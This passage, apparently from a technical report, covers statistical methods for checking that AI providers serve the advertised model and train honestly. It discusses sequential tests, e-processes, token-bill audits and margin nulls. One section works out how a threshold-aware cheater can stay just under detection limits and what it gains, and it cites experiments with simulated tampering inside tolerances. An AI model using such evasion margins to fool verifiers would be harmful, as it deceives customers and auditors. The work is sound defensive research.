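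Researchers often accept some false findings without knowing which ones they are. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), 77 of 166 comparisons remain significant with the false discovery rate controlled at q = 5%, so about four of the 77 could be false. If these were 77 companies facing a fine, each would be entitled to ask about the evidence against it alone. Each company therefore needs its own limit on the probability of a false accusation, covering every check and every repeated audit of that company.

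The average share of false flags is even less reassuring when the checks are dependent. Benjamini-Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for common kinds of positive dependence, which a shared driver would usually create. For arbitrary dependence, a stricter version divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 9.8 for 10,000 checks. Even where the ordinary version is valid, a shared shift can produce no false flags in most runs and thousands in a few. The expected share of false flags stays below 5%, but an honest trainer in one of those few runs faces thousands of flags, all of them false.

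The same procedure is suitable when all the flags concern one party and one mistaken flag does limited harm. Niu and colleagues use it to list the documents that a developer probably trained on, and they describe such a list as reliable enough to support legal review. If up to ten of a publisher's 200 flagged documents are mistakes, its claim is largely intact, and a court could reduce the damages accordingly. However, at q = 5%, a developer who used none of the documents still has up to a 5% chance of facing a list made up entirely of mistakes. Niu and colleagues use a separate test on the whole collection to check whether the developer used any of it, and a publisher should set that test's false accusation rate according to the harm of suing an innocent developer.

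## How does weak evidence from many steps or tokens add up?

Tampering can raise every score slightly without making any single token or training step look suspicious. A verifier can still detect it by summing n scores, because a constant shift adds up in proportion to n, while the noise in the sum grows only with √n if the scores are independent. Small differences between honest providers also add up this way, which limits what the method can detect.

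### The number of tokens a small shift requires

Suppose honest scores average μ with a standard deviation of σ, and tampering raises each score by δ standard deviations. The average of n independent honest scores then varies around μ with a standard deviation of σ/√n, known as the standard error. To limit the false accusation rate to α, the verifier flags a provider whose average exceeds

μ + z_α × σ/√n

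where z_α is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability α. A tampering provider's average varies around μ + δσ instead. It crosses the threshold with probability 1 − β, the power, if μ + δσ lies z_β standard errors above the threshold. So δσ must equal (z_α + z_β) × σ/√n, and

n = ((z_α + z_β) / δ)²

For a false accusation rate of 0.1%, z_α is 3.09, and for a power of 95%, z_β is 1.645. If tampering shifts each token's score by 0.05 standard deviations, the verifier needs (4.735/0.05)², or about 9,000 tokens. Halving the shift quadruples this number. With the shift still at 0.05, lowering the false accusation rate from 0.1% to one in a million raises the number only to about 16,400.

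Shifts of this size occur in practice. Karvonen and colleagues measured surprisal, which needs no shared seed, on models with 4-bit weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, average surprisal rose from 0.50 to 0.56. The standard deviation for the honest model was 0.92, so the shift was about 0.065 standard deviations, and by the formula the test needs about 5,300 tokens. For Qwen3-8B the shift was about 0.03 standard deviations, so the test needs tens of thousands of tokens.

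The formula gives the number of scores needed if they are independent. If a provider's answers are 500 tokens long and the scores of any two tokens in the same answer have a correlation of 0.01, the verifier needs about six times as many tokens, or roughly 108 answers. In training, it is better to count replayed segments than steps, because each replay starts from the trainer's own checkpoint and the noise does not carry over from one segment to the next.

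### Wald's sequential test

A verifier who always collects 9,000 tokens wastes many of them on clear cases. The statistician Abraham Wald published a more economical procedure in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. After each token, the verifier updates the likelihood ratio (LR) of everything seen so far and applies this rule:

| Likelihood ratio so far | Action |
|---|---|
| LR ≥ (1 − β)/α, here 950 | Flag the provider and stop |
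| LR ≤ β/(1 − α), here about 0.05 | Pass the provider and stop |
| Anything in between | Score another token |

The upper limit controls false accusations because any sequence of scores that ends in a flag is at least 950 times as probable under tampering as under honest noise. These sequences have a total probability of about 95% under tampering, so their total probability under honest noise is at most about 95%/950, or 0.1%.

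If the scores follow a bell curve and x is a token's score in standard deviations above the honest mean, the token adds δx − δ²/2 to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. When tampering is present and δ = 0.05, each token adds 0.00125 on average. The test then stops at ln 950 = 6.86 in 95% of cases and at −2.99 in the rest, an average of 6.36. It therefore needs about 6.36/0.00125 ≈ 5,100 tokens on average, compared with 9,000 for the fixed test. For an honest provider, the average is about 2,400.

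These are averages, and an individual test can run past 9,000 tokens. Slow cases are common when the real shift is 0.025 standard deviations, halfway between the two hypotheses. The log ratio then has no trend, and the test takes about 8,200 tokens on average. It flags the provider 30% of the time, compared with 24% for the fixed test.

Wald's test also requires knowing the distribution of scores under both hypotheses. If scores occasionally take very large values but the verifier assumes a bell curve, one such value will make the likelihood ratio too high, and the verifier may flag an honest provider.

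### Token gaps under a shared seed

Removing noise also reduces the number of tokens needed. Most of the variation in surprisal comes from the random sampling of tokens and doesn't help identify the model. The shared-seed test of Karvonen and colleagues eliminates this variation, so any gap between the provider's token and the verifier's comes only from honest noise or tampering. A surprisal test needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens as the shared-seed test to detect quantization.

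Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. They capped the largest gaps so that a few extreme values could not dominate, then averaged the gaps over batches of 1 to 10,000 tokens. In some cases, a well-chosen cap cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

The next table shows how evidence accumulated for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. Here the provider stores the model's cache in 8 bits to save memory. The cache holds intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens. Each cell gives the area under the whole ROC curve, followed by the area for false accusation rates below 1%, rescaled so that 0.5 still means chance.

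| Tokens averaged | 4-bit model weights | 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 / 0.792 | 0.832 / 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 / 0.977 | 0.922 / 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

The headline AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens covers all false accusation rates. For rates below 1%, the area after 300 tokens is 0.977, which corresponds to an average power of about 95%. The difference is larger for the quantized cache, where the full AUC after 300 tokens is 0.922 but the average power at false accusation rates below 1% is only about 18%. On the two smaller models, detecting the quantized cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The activation test also scores slightly below its headline figure at false accusation rates below 1%, with 0.985 after two tokens and 1.000 after four.

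A quantized cache takes so many tokens to detect because it rarely changes the output. With small misconfigurations, more than 95% of tokens often matched the trusted copy's, and every match has a gap of zero, so the evidence comes from the few remaining tokens.

These token counts are probably optimistic for a small audit. Karvonen and colleagues drew each batch of 300 tokens at random from all the tokens of a configuration, so the tokens in a batch came from many answers. An auditor who takes 300 consecutive tokens from one answer has fewer independent measurements.

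The verifier also loses sensitivity if it doesn't know the provider's hardware and has to accept several honest set-ups. This made almost no difference for the two 8B models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, the test couldn't detect a provider that set the temperature to 1.1 instead of 1.0. It had no power below the 1% false accusation rate even with 10,000 tokens, while a verifier with the same hardware and software as the provider needed only a few thousand.

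The published averages suggest why. On an H200 GPU, the same type as the verifier's, honest gaps averaged 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.02. On a single A100, an older GPU, they averaged 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Gaps from the 4-bit model averaged 0.05. With the sample-size formula adjusted for the unequal spreads, the verifier needs about 100 tokens to tell the 4-bit model from an honest H200 and about 1,600 to tell it from an honest A100. These estimates are crude because the averages are rounded, and capping the gaps changes them, but the verifier clearly needs many more tokens when the honest GPU is noisier.

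### Stopping whenever the evidence looks strong

Audits rarely follow a fixed plan. A customer might test a provider with 1,000 tokens, find the result suspicious but inconclusive, and test another 1,000. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the verifier chose the sample size beforehand. If a verifier computes a two-sided p-value at five equally spaced points and flags the provider when any of them is below 5%, it will flag 14% of honest providers. With 20 equally spaced points, it will flag 25%.

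Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a verifier who keeps checking the p-value indefinitely is certain to reject a true null eventually. The rejection threshold for the sum of scores grows with √n, but over a long enough run the sum of honest scores will at some point exceed any fixed multiple of √n.

An e-process avoids this problem. It is a running measure of evidence E that never falls below zero, and whose expected value under the null is at most 1 at whatever moment the verifier decides to stop. The betting wealth that Bharti and colleagues used for many streams is one example. Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, then says that

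P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

for any honest party. The proof is short. Suppose the verifier stops the first time E reaches 1/α. If that happened with a probability greater than α, the expected value of E at that moment would be greater than α × 1/α = 1, which contradicts the definition. A verifier who wants a false accusation rate of 0.1% can therefore look after every token and flag the provider if E ever reaches 1,000.

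The simplest e-process is the likelihood ratio. Karvonen and colleagues found that about 99% of tokens from Qwen3-8B matched when the provider was honest, and about 97% when its cache was quantized. Suppose the verifier uses these rounded rates and looks only at whether each token matches. A mismatch is three times as likely with the quantized cache (3% against 1%), so it multiplies E by 3. A match multiplies E by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If 15 of the first 500 tokens are mismatches, E is about 720, and at this rate it passes 1,000 after about 525 tokens. If only five are mismatches, E is about 0.01. The same rule is valid for any honest provider whose mismatch rate is 1% or lower, because E then does not grow on average.

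Allowing the test to stop at any time requires only slightly more tokens. In the example with a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, E reaches 1,000 after about 5,500 tokens on average, compared with 5,100 for Wald's test. Unlike Wald's test, a test based on E will eventually detect every provider that tampers by that amount, but it has no rule for clearing an honest provider.

To clear a provider, the verifier can run a second e-process with the two hypotheses swapped, so the null hypothesis is that the provider tampered by the stated amount. With a 5% limit on missed fraud, the verifier clears the provider when this second process reaches 20, which happens when the original ratio falls to 1/20. The two thresholds, 1,000 and 1/20, are almost the same as Wald's.

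Zhou and colleagues build a pair of this kind for finding weaknesses in AI systems, where auditors often examine only 10 to 50 cases and choose each one based on the last. One null hypothesis is that the system performs well enough in every sizeable group of cases. The other is that the auditor's search will find a group where it doesn't. Rejecting this second null shows only that the system passed that auditor's search, unless the search is certain to find any weakness that exists. Similarly, clearing a provider rules out only the kind and size of tampering specified in the test.

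The verifier has to choose the size of shift to bet on before seeing the scores. If it bets on 0.05 when the real shift is 0.025, the process doesn't grow on average. Zhou and colleagues therefore also use versions that estimate the shift from earlier observations and use that estimate for the next bet. The test stays valid because each bet is fixed before its outcome is known.

### A sequential audit of token bills

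Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, apply an e-process to a different fraud. Most providers charge by the token, but the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. Customers see the text but not how the model split it, so a provider could report more tokens than the model generated. In the paper's example, a model writes "Tangier, Morocco" with four tokens and the provider bills for seven.

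The auditor needs access to the model's next-token probabilities, either because the weights are public or because a regulator requires it. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model uses on average to write exactly that text. The evidence from answer i is

E_i = reported number of tokens − estimated average

For an honest provider, E_i can be positive or negative but averages zero. The auditor bets on this evidence as Bharti and colleagues do, multiplying the wealth M by 1 + λE_i after each answer, and flags the provider when M exceeds 1/α. If every bill were two tokens too high and λ were 0.05, M would grow by 10% per answer and pass 20, the limit for α = 5%, after 32 answers.

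The estimate of the average must be unbiased, because any consistent error compounds from one answer to the next. The auditor samples ways of splitting the text and weights each one by its probability under the model. A weighted average of a fixed number of samples would be slightly biased, so the method draws the number of samples at random and applies a correction that removes the bias.

In experiments with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the audit detected several kinds of overbilling after fewer than about 70 answers, while keeping the false accusation rate below 5%. That limit is loose for an accusation of fraud. Lowering it to 0.1% raises the threshold for M from 20 to 1,000. If M kept growing at the same rate, reaching the new threshold would take about 2.3 times as many answers, or about 160 instead of 70.

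Under the null hypothesis, the provider reports every token faithfully and the auditor's probabilities match the provider's. If the two run the model at different numerical precision, the estimated average may be slightly wrong even for an honest provider. Velasco and colleagues relate the difficulty of detection to the average number of extra tokens per answer, and an overcharge too small to matter to customers would also take the longest to detect.

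### Matching the statistic to the pattern of tampering

Averaging the scores works best when tampering shifts every score slightly, but it works poorly when tampering changes a few scores a lot or begins late in the run. The following table compares three statistics on 10,000 independent scores that follow a bell curve, with each statistic's threshold set for a false accusation rate of 0.1%. The tail count is the number of scores above 3.09 standard deviations. An honest provider has about ten such scores, and the verifier flags 22 or more.

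| Pattern of tampering | Average | Tail count | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores rise by 0.05 standard deviations | 97% | 0.5% | about 11% |
| 50 scattered scores rise by 3 | 6% | 99% | about 1% |
| The last 1,000 scores rise by 0.2 | 14% | 0.2% | about 93% |

Looking for rare, large deviations can reveal changes that an average misses. *API-TAIL* counts answers in the tail because partial substitution changes only some answers. Karvonen and colleagues found that focusing on the tail also helps with tokens. They simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, chose between the model's top two candidates with equal probability. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap did not separate the bug from the pooled honest runs. When they set every gap below the 99.99th percentile of honest gaps to zero before averaging, the test separated them perfectly at 10,000 tokens.

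A tail count requires a cutoff, and the best cutoff depends on how large the deviations are. Higher criticism, a statistic that David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed in 2004 from an idea of John Tukey's, tries many cutoffs. It converts each score into a p-value, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and computes

HC = max over i of √m × (i/m − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎ × (1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

For each cutoff, this is how many more p-values fall below it than expected, in standard deviations. In the second row of the table, the excess is about 2.0 standard deviations for p-values below 5%, 3.7 for those below 1%, and 7.3 for those below 0.1%. As with the maximum over many layers, the verifier has to calibrate HC on honest runs. Very small p-values make the statistic unstable, so users often leave out those below 1/m.

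**A change partway through.** A provider may switch to a cheaper model when traffic rises, and a trainer may alter only the last part of a run. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control. It adds up the log likelihood ratio but starts again from zero whenever the sum becomes negative:

W_new = max(0, W_old + δx − δ²/2)

Scores from the honest early part of the run therefore can't offset the evidence from after the change. In the table, CUSUM uses δ = 0.2, the shift in the last row, and raises an alarm when W reaches about 12.

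CUSUM will eventually flag every honest provider if it runs forever, so users report the average time between false alarms. A verifier who wants to limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole audit can instead average the likelihood ratios over all possible starting points of the change, which also gives an e-process. With 10,000 possible starting points, the ratio for the true starting point must reach about ten million instead of 1,000. At a shift of 0.2, reaching this higher threshold takes about 460 more tokens. Zhou and colleagues also extend their e-processes to detect changes of this kind.

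### Fixing the number of queries in advance

IRIS, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, requests short random strings from an endpoint, such as 16 bits or eight digits. Language models are poor at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way. A classifier trained on answers from known models scores how unlike the advertised model each answer is. To detect full substitution, where every request goes to another model, IRIS averages the scores. To detect partial substitution, where only some do, it counts the answers that score above a high threshold.

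The two statistics need very different numbers of queries. Suppose a share ε of requests goes to the substitute, a share q of the substitute's answers are tells, and the advertised model almost never produces one. The probability that m queries contain no tell is then (1 − εq)^m, so the probability of missed fraud falls to β after about

m = ln(1/β) / (εq)

queries. With ε = 10%, q = 50% and β = 5%, that is 60 queries. Halving the share of substituted requests doubles the number of queries, whereas a test based on the average would need four times as many. In an experiment with commercial models, the typical number was about 8 queries for a share of 40%, 16 for 20%, 32 for 10% and 64 for 5%, as the formula predicts. Those figures correspond to an AUC of 0.95, not to a fixed false accusation rate, but the same pattern held when the researchers fixed the rate at 1% or 5% for clearly different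 models.

Using tells requires many honest answers for calibration. If a verifier sends 60 queries and flags a provider after a single tell, it has to show that fewer than 0.08% of honest answers are tells to keep the overall false accusation rate at 5%. By the paper's estimate, 1,000 honest answers can support an audit of at most 16 queries at the 5% level, and 10,000 can support 166.

Some models are too similar to separate in this way. The researchers paired 17 commercial models, giving 272 combinations of an advertised model and a substitute, and set aside 54 as indeterminate before testing. Many of these involved close relatives, such as different sizes of Qwen3. For the other 218, the audit detected 30% substitution with a power of 0.85 after 80 queries. Its false accusation rate averaged 1.7%, but it was above 5% for 7.8% of the pairs and reached 56% for one. A more conservative test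 lowered the average to 0.65%, but the rate for one pair was still 39%. For that pair, the honest sample used for calibration happened to contain no tells, although about 6% of the honest answers in the audit were tells.

Before contacting the suspect endpoint, IRIS uses a small pilot on known models to estimate how many queries it needs, so a customer knows the price of the audit in advance and can contest the plan. However, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the pilot. In one check with a target power of 90%, the average power was 73%, and only 18% of the usable pairs met the target. Each pair's calibration had relied on about 33 answers. A sequential test would keep collecting evidence in such cases, and the paper suggests using the estimated number of queries as its upper limit.

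The experiments also support counting queries instead of tokens. When one response was used to identify which of three models had answered, accuracy was 94% for strings of 16 symbols, 100% for 32 and 83% for 128, so longer answers did not reliably help. More queries helped if they were independent. In a simulation, power fell from 1.00 to 0.77 when the gateway sent requests to the substitute in blocks averaging 16, with the same total number of queries and the same share of substituted requests.

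### Honest bias and the margin null

All these tests assume that honest scores have exactly the expected mean. If an honest provider's GPU raises its scores by 0.01 standard deviations, the shift at 9,000 tokens is 0.95 standard errors, enough to raise the false accusation rate from 0.1% to 1.6%. At 100,000 tokens the shift is 3.2 standard errors, which is above the threshold of 3.09, so the verifier will flag the provider more than half the time. At a million tokens, the verifier will flag it almost every time.

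An e-process doesn't solve this problem, because Ville's inequality limits false accusations only if the null hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio for a shift of 0.05 is fairly robust to a bias of 0.01, which is closer to zero than to 0.05. Its chance of ever reaching 1,000 rises from 0.1% to about 1.6%, however long the test runs. A version that estimates the size of the shift from the data would eventually settle on 0.01, and it would be certain to flag the honest provider if the test ran long enough.

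Detectable differences between services seem to be common. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared providers that offered the same open-weight model through one marketplace, using 80 answers to each of two prompts from each provider, and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. The providers in some pairs advertised the same numerical precision. If a test with a null hypothesis of exact equality had used one provider in each pair as the reference, it would have flagged the other in almost every pair.

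The verifier can allow for these differences by testing the null that the shift is no larger than a margin m. It flags the provider only if the average is above

μ + mσ + z_α × σ/√n

and the sample-size formula becomes

n = ((z_α + z_β) / (δ − m))²

For a false accusation rate of 0.1%, a power of 95% and a shift from tampering of 0.05 standard deviations, the margin has this effect:

| Margin (standard deviations) | Tokens needed |
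|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 |
| 0.01 | 14,000 |
| 0.02 | 24,900 |
| 0.03 | 56,100 |
| 0.04 | 224,000 |
| 0.05 or more | no number is enough |

If the shift equals the margin, the verifier flags the provider 0.1% of the time whatever the sample size. If the shift is smaller, the chance of a flag falls towards zero as the sample grows. More data therefore makes the verifier less likely to flag an honest provider, but also less likely to flag one whose tampering stays inside the margin. A margin can also be added to Wald's test and to e-processes, which then compare a shift of δ with a shift of m instead of with zero. With a margin of 0.01, the open-ended likelihood ratio takes about 8,600 tokens on average instead of 5,500.

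The margin has to come from measurements of honest set-ups, and the choice of which to include can determine what the verifier can detect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues found an average gap of 0.06 for honest runs with a different inference program, from Hugging Face, even though they copied the sampling procedure. That is larger than the 0.05 for the model with 4-bit weights. A margin wide enough to cover the Hugging Face runs would make the 4-bit model undetectable by its average gap, however many tokens the verifier used. Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of the main honest pool because the differences were comparable to those of a quantized cache, and they leave it to the user to decide whether such differences are acceptable.

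They also suggest a simpler way to set a margin. The verifier makes a controlled change to a trusted copy, such as quantizing its cache, and tolerates any difference up to the size of the one this causes. The verifier then doesn't have to test every GPU and program that a provider might use, but in this example has chosen not to object to a quantized cache.

A margin applies to one statistic, so a second statistic may detect tampering that falls within the first one's margin. Honest runs on a single A100 had the same average gap as the quantized cache, 0.02, but the largest 0.1% of their gaps were above 4.02, compared with 1.80 for the quantized cache. The quantized cache had slightly more mismatches. Capping the largest gaps reduces the influence of the A100's extreme values, which is probably why the capped average could still separate the quantized cache from the pooled honest runs with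 10,000 tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues checked five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. With that many tokens, a test of exact equality would flag a shift of less than 0.005 standard deviations, so they compared each provider's average gap with those of four local copies rather than giving a simple pass or fail. One copy ran at the reference precision and the other three used different kinds of quantization. One provider fell between the reference copy and the copy with a quantized cache, consistent with what it advertised. Another advertised 8-bit weights and was close to the 8-bit copy. The other three differed more from the reference, but two of them used an older prompt format with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference.

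## How much can a cheater gain by staying just below a known threshold?

The power figures so far are for tampering of a fixed size, such as a 4-bit copy or a gateway that reroutes 10% of its requests. A dishonest provider who knows the test statistic, the threshold and how much honest runs vary can instead choose the largest deviation that still passes. The verifier needs to know how large a deviation this threshold-aware opponent can get away with and what the opponent could do with it.

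### What the opponent knows before submitting

Suppose a verifier measures the test statistic in standard deviations of honest noise and flags anything above 3.09, for a false accusation rate of 0.1%. Some opponents can choose an average shift Δ but can't control the noise that is added to it. The verifier flags such an opponent with probability

P(flag) = 1 − Φ(3.09 − Δ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a value from a bell curve falls below z. At a shift of 3.09, the verifier catches the opponent half the time. An opponent who accepts a 5% risk has to keep the shift to about 1.45.

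An opponent who can compute the final statistic before submitting can see how much noise its run picked up, then deviate as far as possible while keeping the statistic below the threshold of 3.09. The verifier never flags this opponent, although it flags one in 1,000 honest providers, who don't check their own scores. The test therefore has no power against this opponent for any deviation below the threshold.

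How much the provider can predict depends on where the noise comes from. A comparison of two runs contains noise from the provider's run, which the provider can see, and noise from the verifier's replay. If the replay is deterministic and the provider has the same hardware, it can run the replay itself and learn the result in advance. If the replay adds fresh noise with standard deviation v, measured in standard deviations of the total noise, a provider that accepts a 5% risk of being flagged can raise the test statistic to 3.09 − 1.645v before the replay noise is added. That limit is 1.45 if all the noise comes from the replay, 1.93 if half the variance does, and 3.09 if none does. A commitment stops the provider from changing its answer after the verifier has chosen what to check, but the provider can still do these calculations beforehand.

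### Per-step cutoffs and running totals

Many verification schemes compare each training step or block of work with its own tolerance. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 steps and flags the run if any step's score exceeds 4 standard deviations. An honest run has a 3% chance of being flagged. A cheater who raises every step's score by 0.5 standard deviations has only a 21% chance of being flagged, because noise must still add 3.5 standard deviations to some step's score to push it over the cutoff.

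A test of the average over all 1,000 steps easily detects the same cheater. The standard error of the average is 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, so a shift of 0.5 is 15.8 standard errors from zero. The next table compares the per-step cutoff with a test of the average at a false accusation rate of 0.1%, assuming independent steps.

| Shift in every step (standard deviations) | Flagged by the per-step cutoff | Distance of the average from zero (standard errors) | Flagged by the average |
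|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 3% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 1.6 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 3.2 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 6.3 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 15.8 | 100% |
| 1 | 74% | 31.6 | 100% |

The average detects far smaller shifts, even though it accuses honest runs about 30 times less often.

The gap is wider for an opponent who can compute its scores in advance. Under the per-step rule, it can score up to 4 on every step, for a total of 4,000 standard deviations over 1,000 steps. Under the cumulative rule, the total has to stay below 3.09 × √1,000, or about 98. For a run of 10,000 steps, the limits on the total are 40,000 under the per-step rule and 309 under the cumulative rule. The cumulative rule therefore leaves an opponent less room per step as the run gets longer.

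*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that divides fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, into blocks that each cover a few layers over a few steps. The provider records the numbers at the edges of each block. A client then picks blocks to check, and a protected area of the provider's processor recomputes each one from its recorded starting point and compares the result with the recorded end point, within a floating-point tolerance. Each check is small enough for the protected memory, and the client can check a proprietary model without seeing its weights. But the recorded end of one block is the agreed start of the next, so a cheater gets a new tolerance in every block, and small deviations can add up. To limit the total, a verifier could also sum the signed differences across the blocks it checks. Honest rounding errors would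 mostly cancel, while a deliberate drift in one direction would not.

As with layers that share noise, even a weak correlation between steps requires a higher threshold for the cumulative test. If every pair of the 1,000 steps has a correlation of 0.01, the average shift that fits under the threshold rises from 0.098 to 0.32 standard deviations. The cumulative test can also miss a few very bad steps, so a verifier can run it alongside the per-step test and split the false accusation rate between them. This raises the cumulative threshold from 3.09 to 3.29 standard errors and limits any single step to 4.89 standard deviations. If the steps are independent, the opponent's total allowance then rises from 98 to 104 standard deviations, and it could use all of that in about 21 steps. If those steps were consecutive, a scan over shorter stretches would find them easily, since a total of 104 over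 21 steps is 23 standard errors.

### What the margin is worth to a cheater

A cumulative test removes most of the room except what the margin null allows, the margin being the honest bias that the verifier agrees to tolerate. With a margin of m standard deviations per score, the total that fits under the threshold after n scores is

m × n + 3.09 × √n

The second term becomes negligible as n grows, but the first does not. With a margin of 0.02, the room per score is 0.118 standard deviations after 1,000 scores, 0.030 after 100,000 and 0.021 after ten million.

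Suppose a 4-bit copy of the model shifts token scores by 0.05 standard deviations, which is in the range that Karvonen and colleagues measured, and the verifier's margin is 0.01. A provider that sends a fifth of its traffic to the copy shifts the average by 0.01, which equals the margin, so more testing with this statistic will not expose it. If the copy costs 30% less to run, the provider saves 6% of its costs, compared with 30% if it sent all its traffic to the copy. In general, the share of the full saving that a provider can keep without being detected by this statistic is the margin divided by the shift that full substitution causes.

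With a finite audit, the provider can gain somewhat more. After 100,000 tokens, the test of the average flags a provider half the time if it sends about 40% of its traffic to the copy. After a million tokens, that share falls to about 26%.

Larger penalties don't deter cheating inside the margin. At the margin's edge, the test flags a cheater exactly as often as an honest provider at the limit of the tolerated bias. The power then equals the false accusation rate, so the penalty cancels out of the condition for deterrence, and the only deterrent left is the small chance of losing the gain itself. The verifier can deter this cheating only by narrowing the margin or by using another statistic on which the cheaper copy differs more from honest service.

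### Can a deviation that passes do any harm?

Some opponents want to change a model's answers rather than save money. Two studies, largely by the same researchers, have tested whether opponents who know the thresholds can achieve any useful effect with a deviation small enough to pass.

*TAO* compares the output of each operation in a neural network, such as one matrix multiplication, with a tolerance for that operation. It uses two kinds of tolerance. The empirical thresholds come from the largest differences observed between four types of GPU. The worst-case bounds come from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. For a sum of n numbers, the rounding error is at most about

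n × u × (sum of the absolute values)

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. This bound allows for every rounding going in the same direction. If the roundings are independent and average zero, they mostly cancel, and n can be replaced by 4√n with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 4,096 terms, this makes the bound 16 times tighter.

Real differences can be smaller than the worst-case bounds. For the two language models in the study, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the empirical thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than those bounds. For the image classifier ResNet-152, the thresholds and bounds were similar in size.

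The simulated opponent knew the model, the input and all the thresholds, and could alter intermediate results throughout the network. It tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, where each target was a specific wrong next token. The ranges cover five groups of targets, from tokens the model nearly chose to very unlikely ones. The last column shows the average share of the gap between the original token and the target that failed attempts closed.

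| Tolerance | Successful tampering | Gap closed in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical thresholds | 0% | 3–4% |
| Empirical thresholds, doubled | 0% | 6–8% |
| Empirical thresholds, tripled | 0% | 9–11% |
| Worst-case bound, independent roundings | 0.6–2.4% | 33–40% |
| Worst-case bound, all roundings in one direction | 6–13% | 89–98% |

The opponent's progress grew almost in proportion to the tolerance, so the width of the threshold limited that progress. The opponent also had no successes on the other two models under the empirical thresholds. Under the looser worst-case bound, it succeeded on BERT-large in up to 58.6% of attempts, but the tighter version of the bound reduced this to zero. These results concern small, targeted changes, since a provider who swaps or heavily quantizes the model would typically fall far outside even the worst-case bounds.

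The attack failed on all 1,250 targets per model, which came from 250 inputs. If the inputs count as the independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1.2%. That bound applies only to the attack method the researchers used, and a better one might achieve more within the same tolerance. The protocol also raised no disputes over 1,000 honest inputs, so the corresponding upper bound on the false accusation rate is about 0.3% for the GPUs in the study. The researchers warn that new devices or software could cause disputes with honest providers until someone recalibrates the thresholds.

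*TAO* also examines whether small deviations accumulate within a single pass through the network. Without tampering, differences between GPUs stayed roughly level from the first operations to the last, apart from isolated spikes, so the thresholds don't have to widen with depth. The attacks tested deliberate accumulation by letting the opponent combine small changes to many operations. For training or long answers, the paper proposes finding the earliest step whose difference exceeds the tolerance and settling the dispute there. This doesn't work if every step stays within its tolerance, and the paper does not test how much thousands of tolerated differences in the same direction could change a model.

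Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, address that question more directly because they replay training. The verifier compares gradients, the numbers that determine how each step changes the weights, and allows differences up to a boundary measured between honest runs on different GPUs. The boundary limits the whole distribution of differences, because a single summary number can hide a large change in a few places. They also simulated an opponent who keeps its changes inside the boundary, and therefore is never caught, to measure whether it could change chosen behaviours of the model. The opponent failed in every setting they evaluated, on language, image and diffusion models, even when each replay covered 2,000 training steps.

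Long replays let the provider store and send about 2,000 times less evidence than keeping every step would. But Su and colleagues note that long replays may need a looser boundary, because differences between honest runs have more time to grow. They also criticize older schemes, such as proof-of-learning, that reduce a replayed segment to one distance, because this can leave a tolerance wide enough for an opponent to exploit, especially over long segments.

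Su and colleagues report that the tight boundary rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time under fixed settings, and up to 1.1% of the time when they reused it for other datasets, layers or GPUs. In their scheme, the provider gets paid only if every sampled segment passes. If 0.5% were the rate for one segment, an audit of 20 independent segments would reject an honest provider almost 10% of the time.

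### One constant for quiet and noisy work

Tight thresholds are harder to set when the work is intentionally random. An AI workflow that chains model calls, searches and other tools gives a different answer each time, so the verifier can only check whether the claimed answer resembles the workflow's usual answers. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tests such a check on a small question-answering workflow. The verifier repeats the model call k times and measures the distance from the claimed answer to each new one, using a program that places texts on similar subjects close together. The verifier accepts the claim if the median distance is at most 0.608.

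Alimoğlu chose this threshold on one set of questions and tested it on another, where the verifier accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs of answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs that answered different questions. A dishonest operator would more plausibly give a wrong answer to the question it was asked. The verifier accepted 26 of 29 such fabrications with one re-execution and 27 of 29 with five. The fabrications had a median distance of 0.24, well below the threshold, so estimating the distance more precisely through repeated sampling only made the verifier more certain to accept them.

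The threshold was loose because it had to fit the noisiest question. Honest answers were typically only 0.088 apart, about a seventh of what the rule allowed. Alimoğlu therefore tried a threshold that depends on the re-executions themselves:

threshold = average distance between re-executions + one standard deviation of those distances

Suppose five re-executions of an easy question differ by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The threshold is then 0.14, and a fabrication that differs by 0.24 fails. If the re-executions of a vaguer question differ by 0.35 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.43 and the same fabrication passes.

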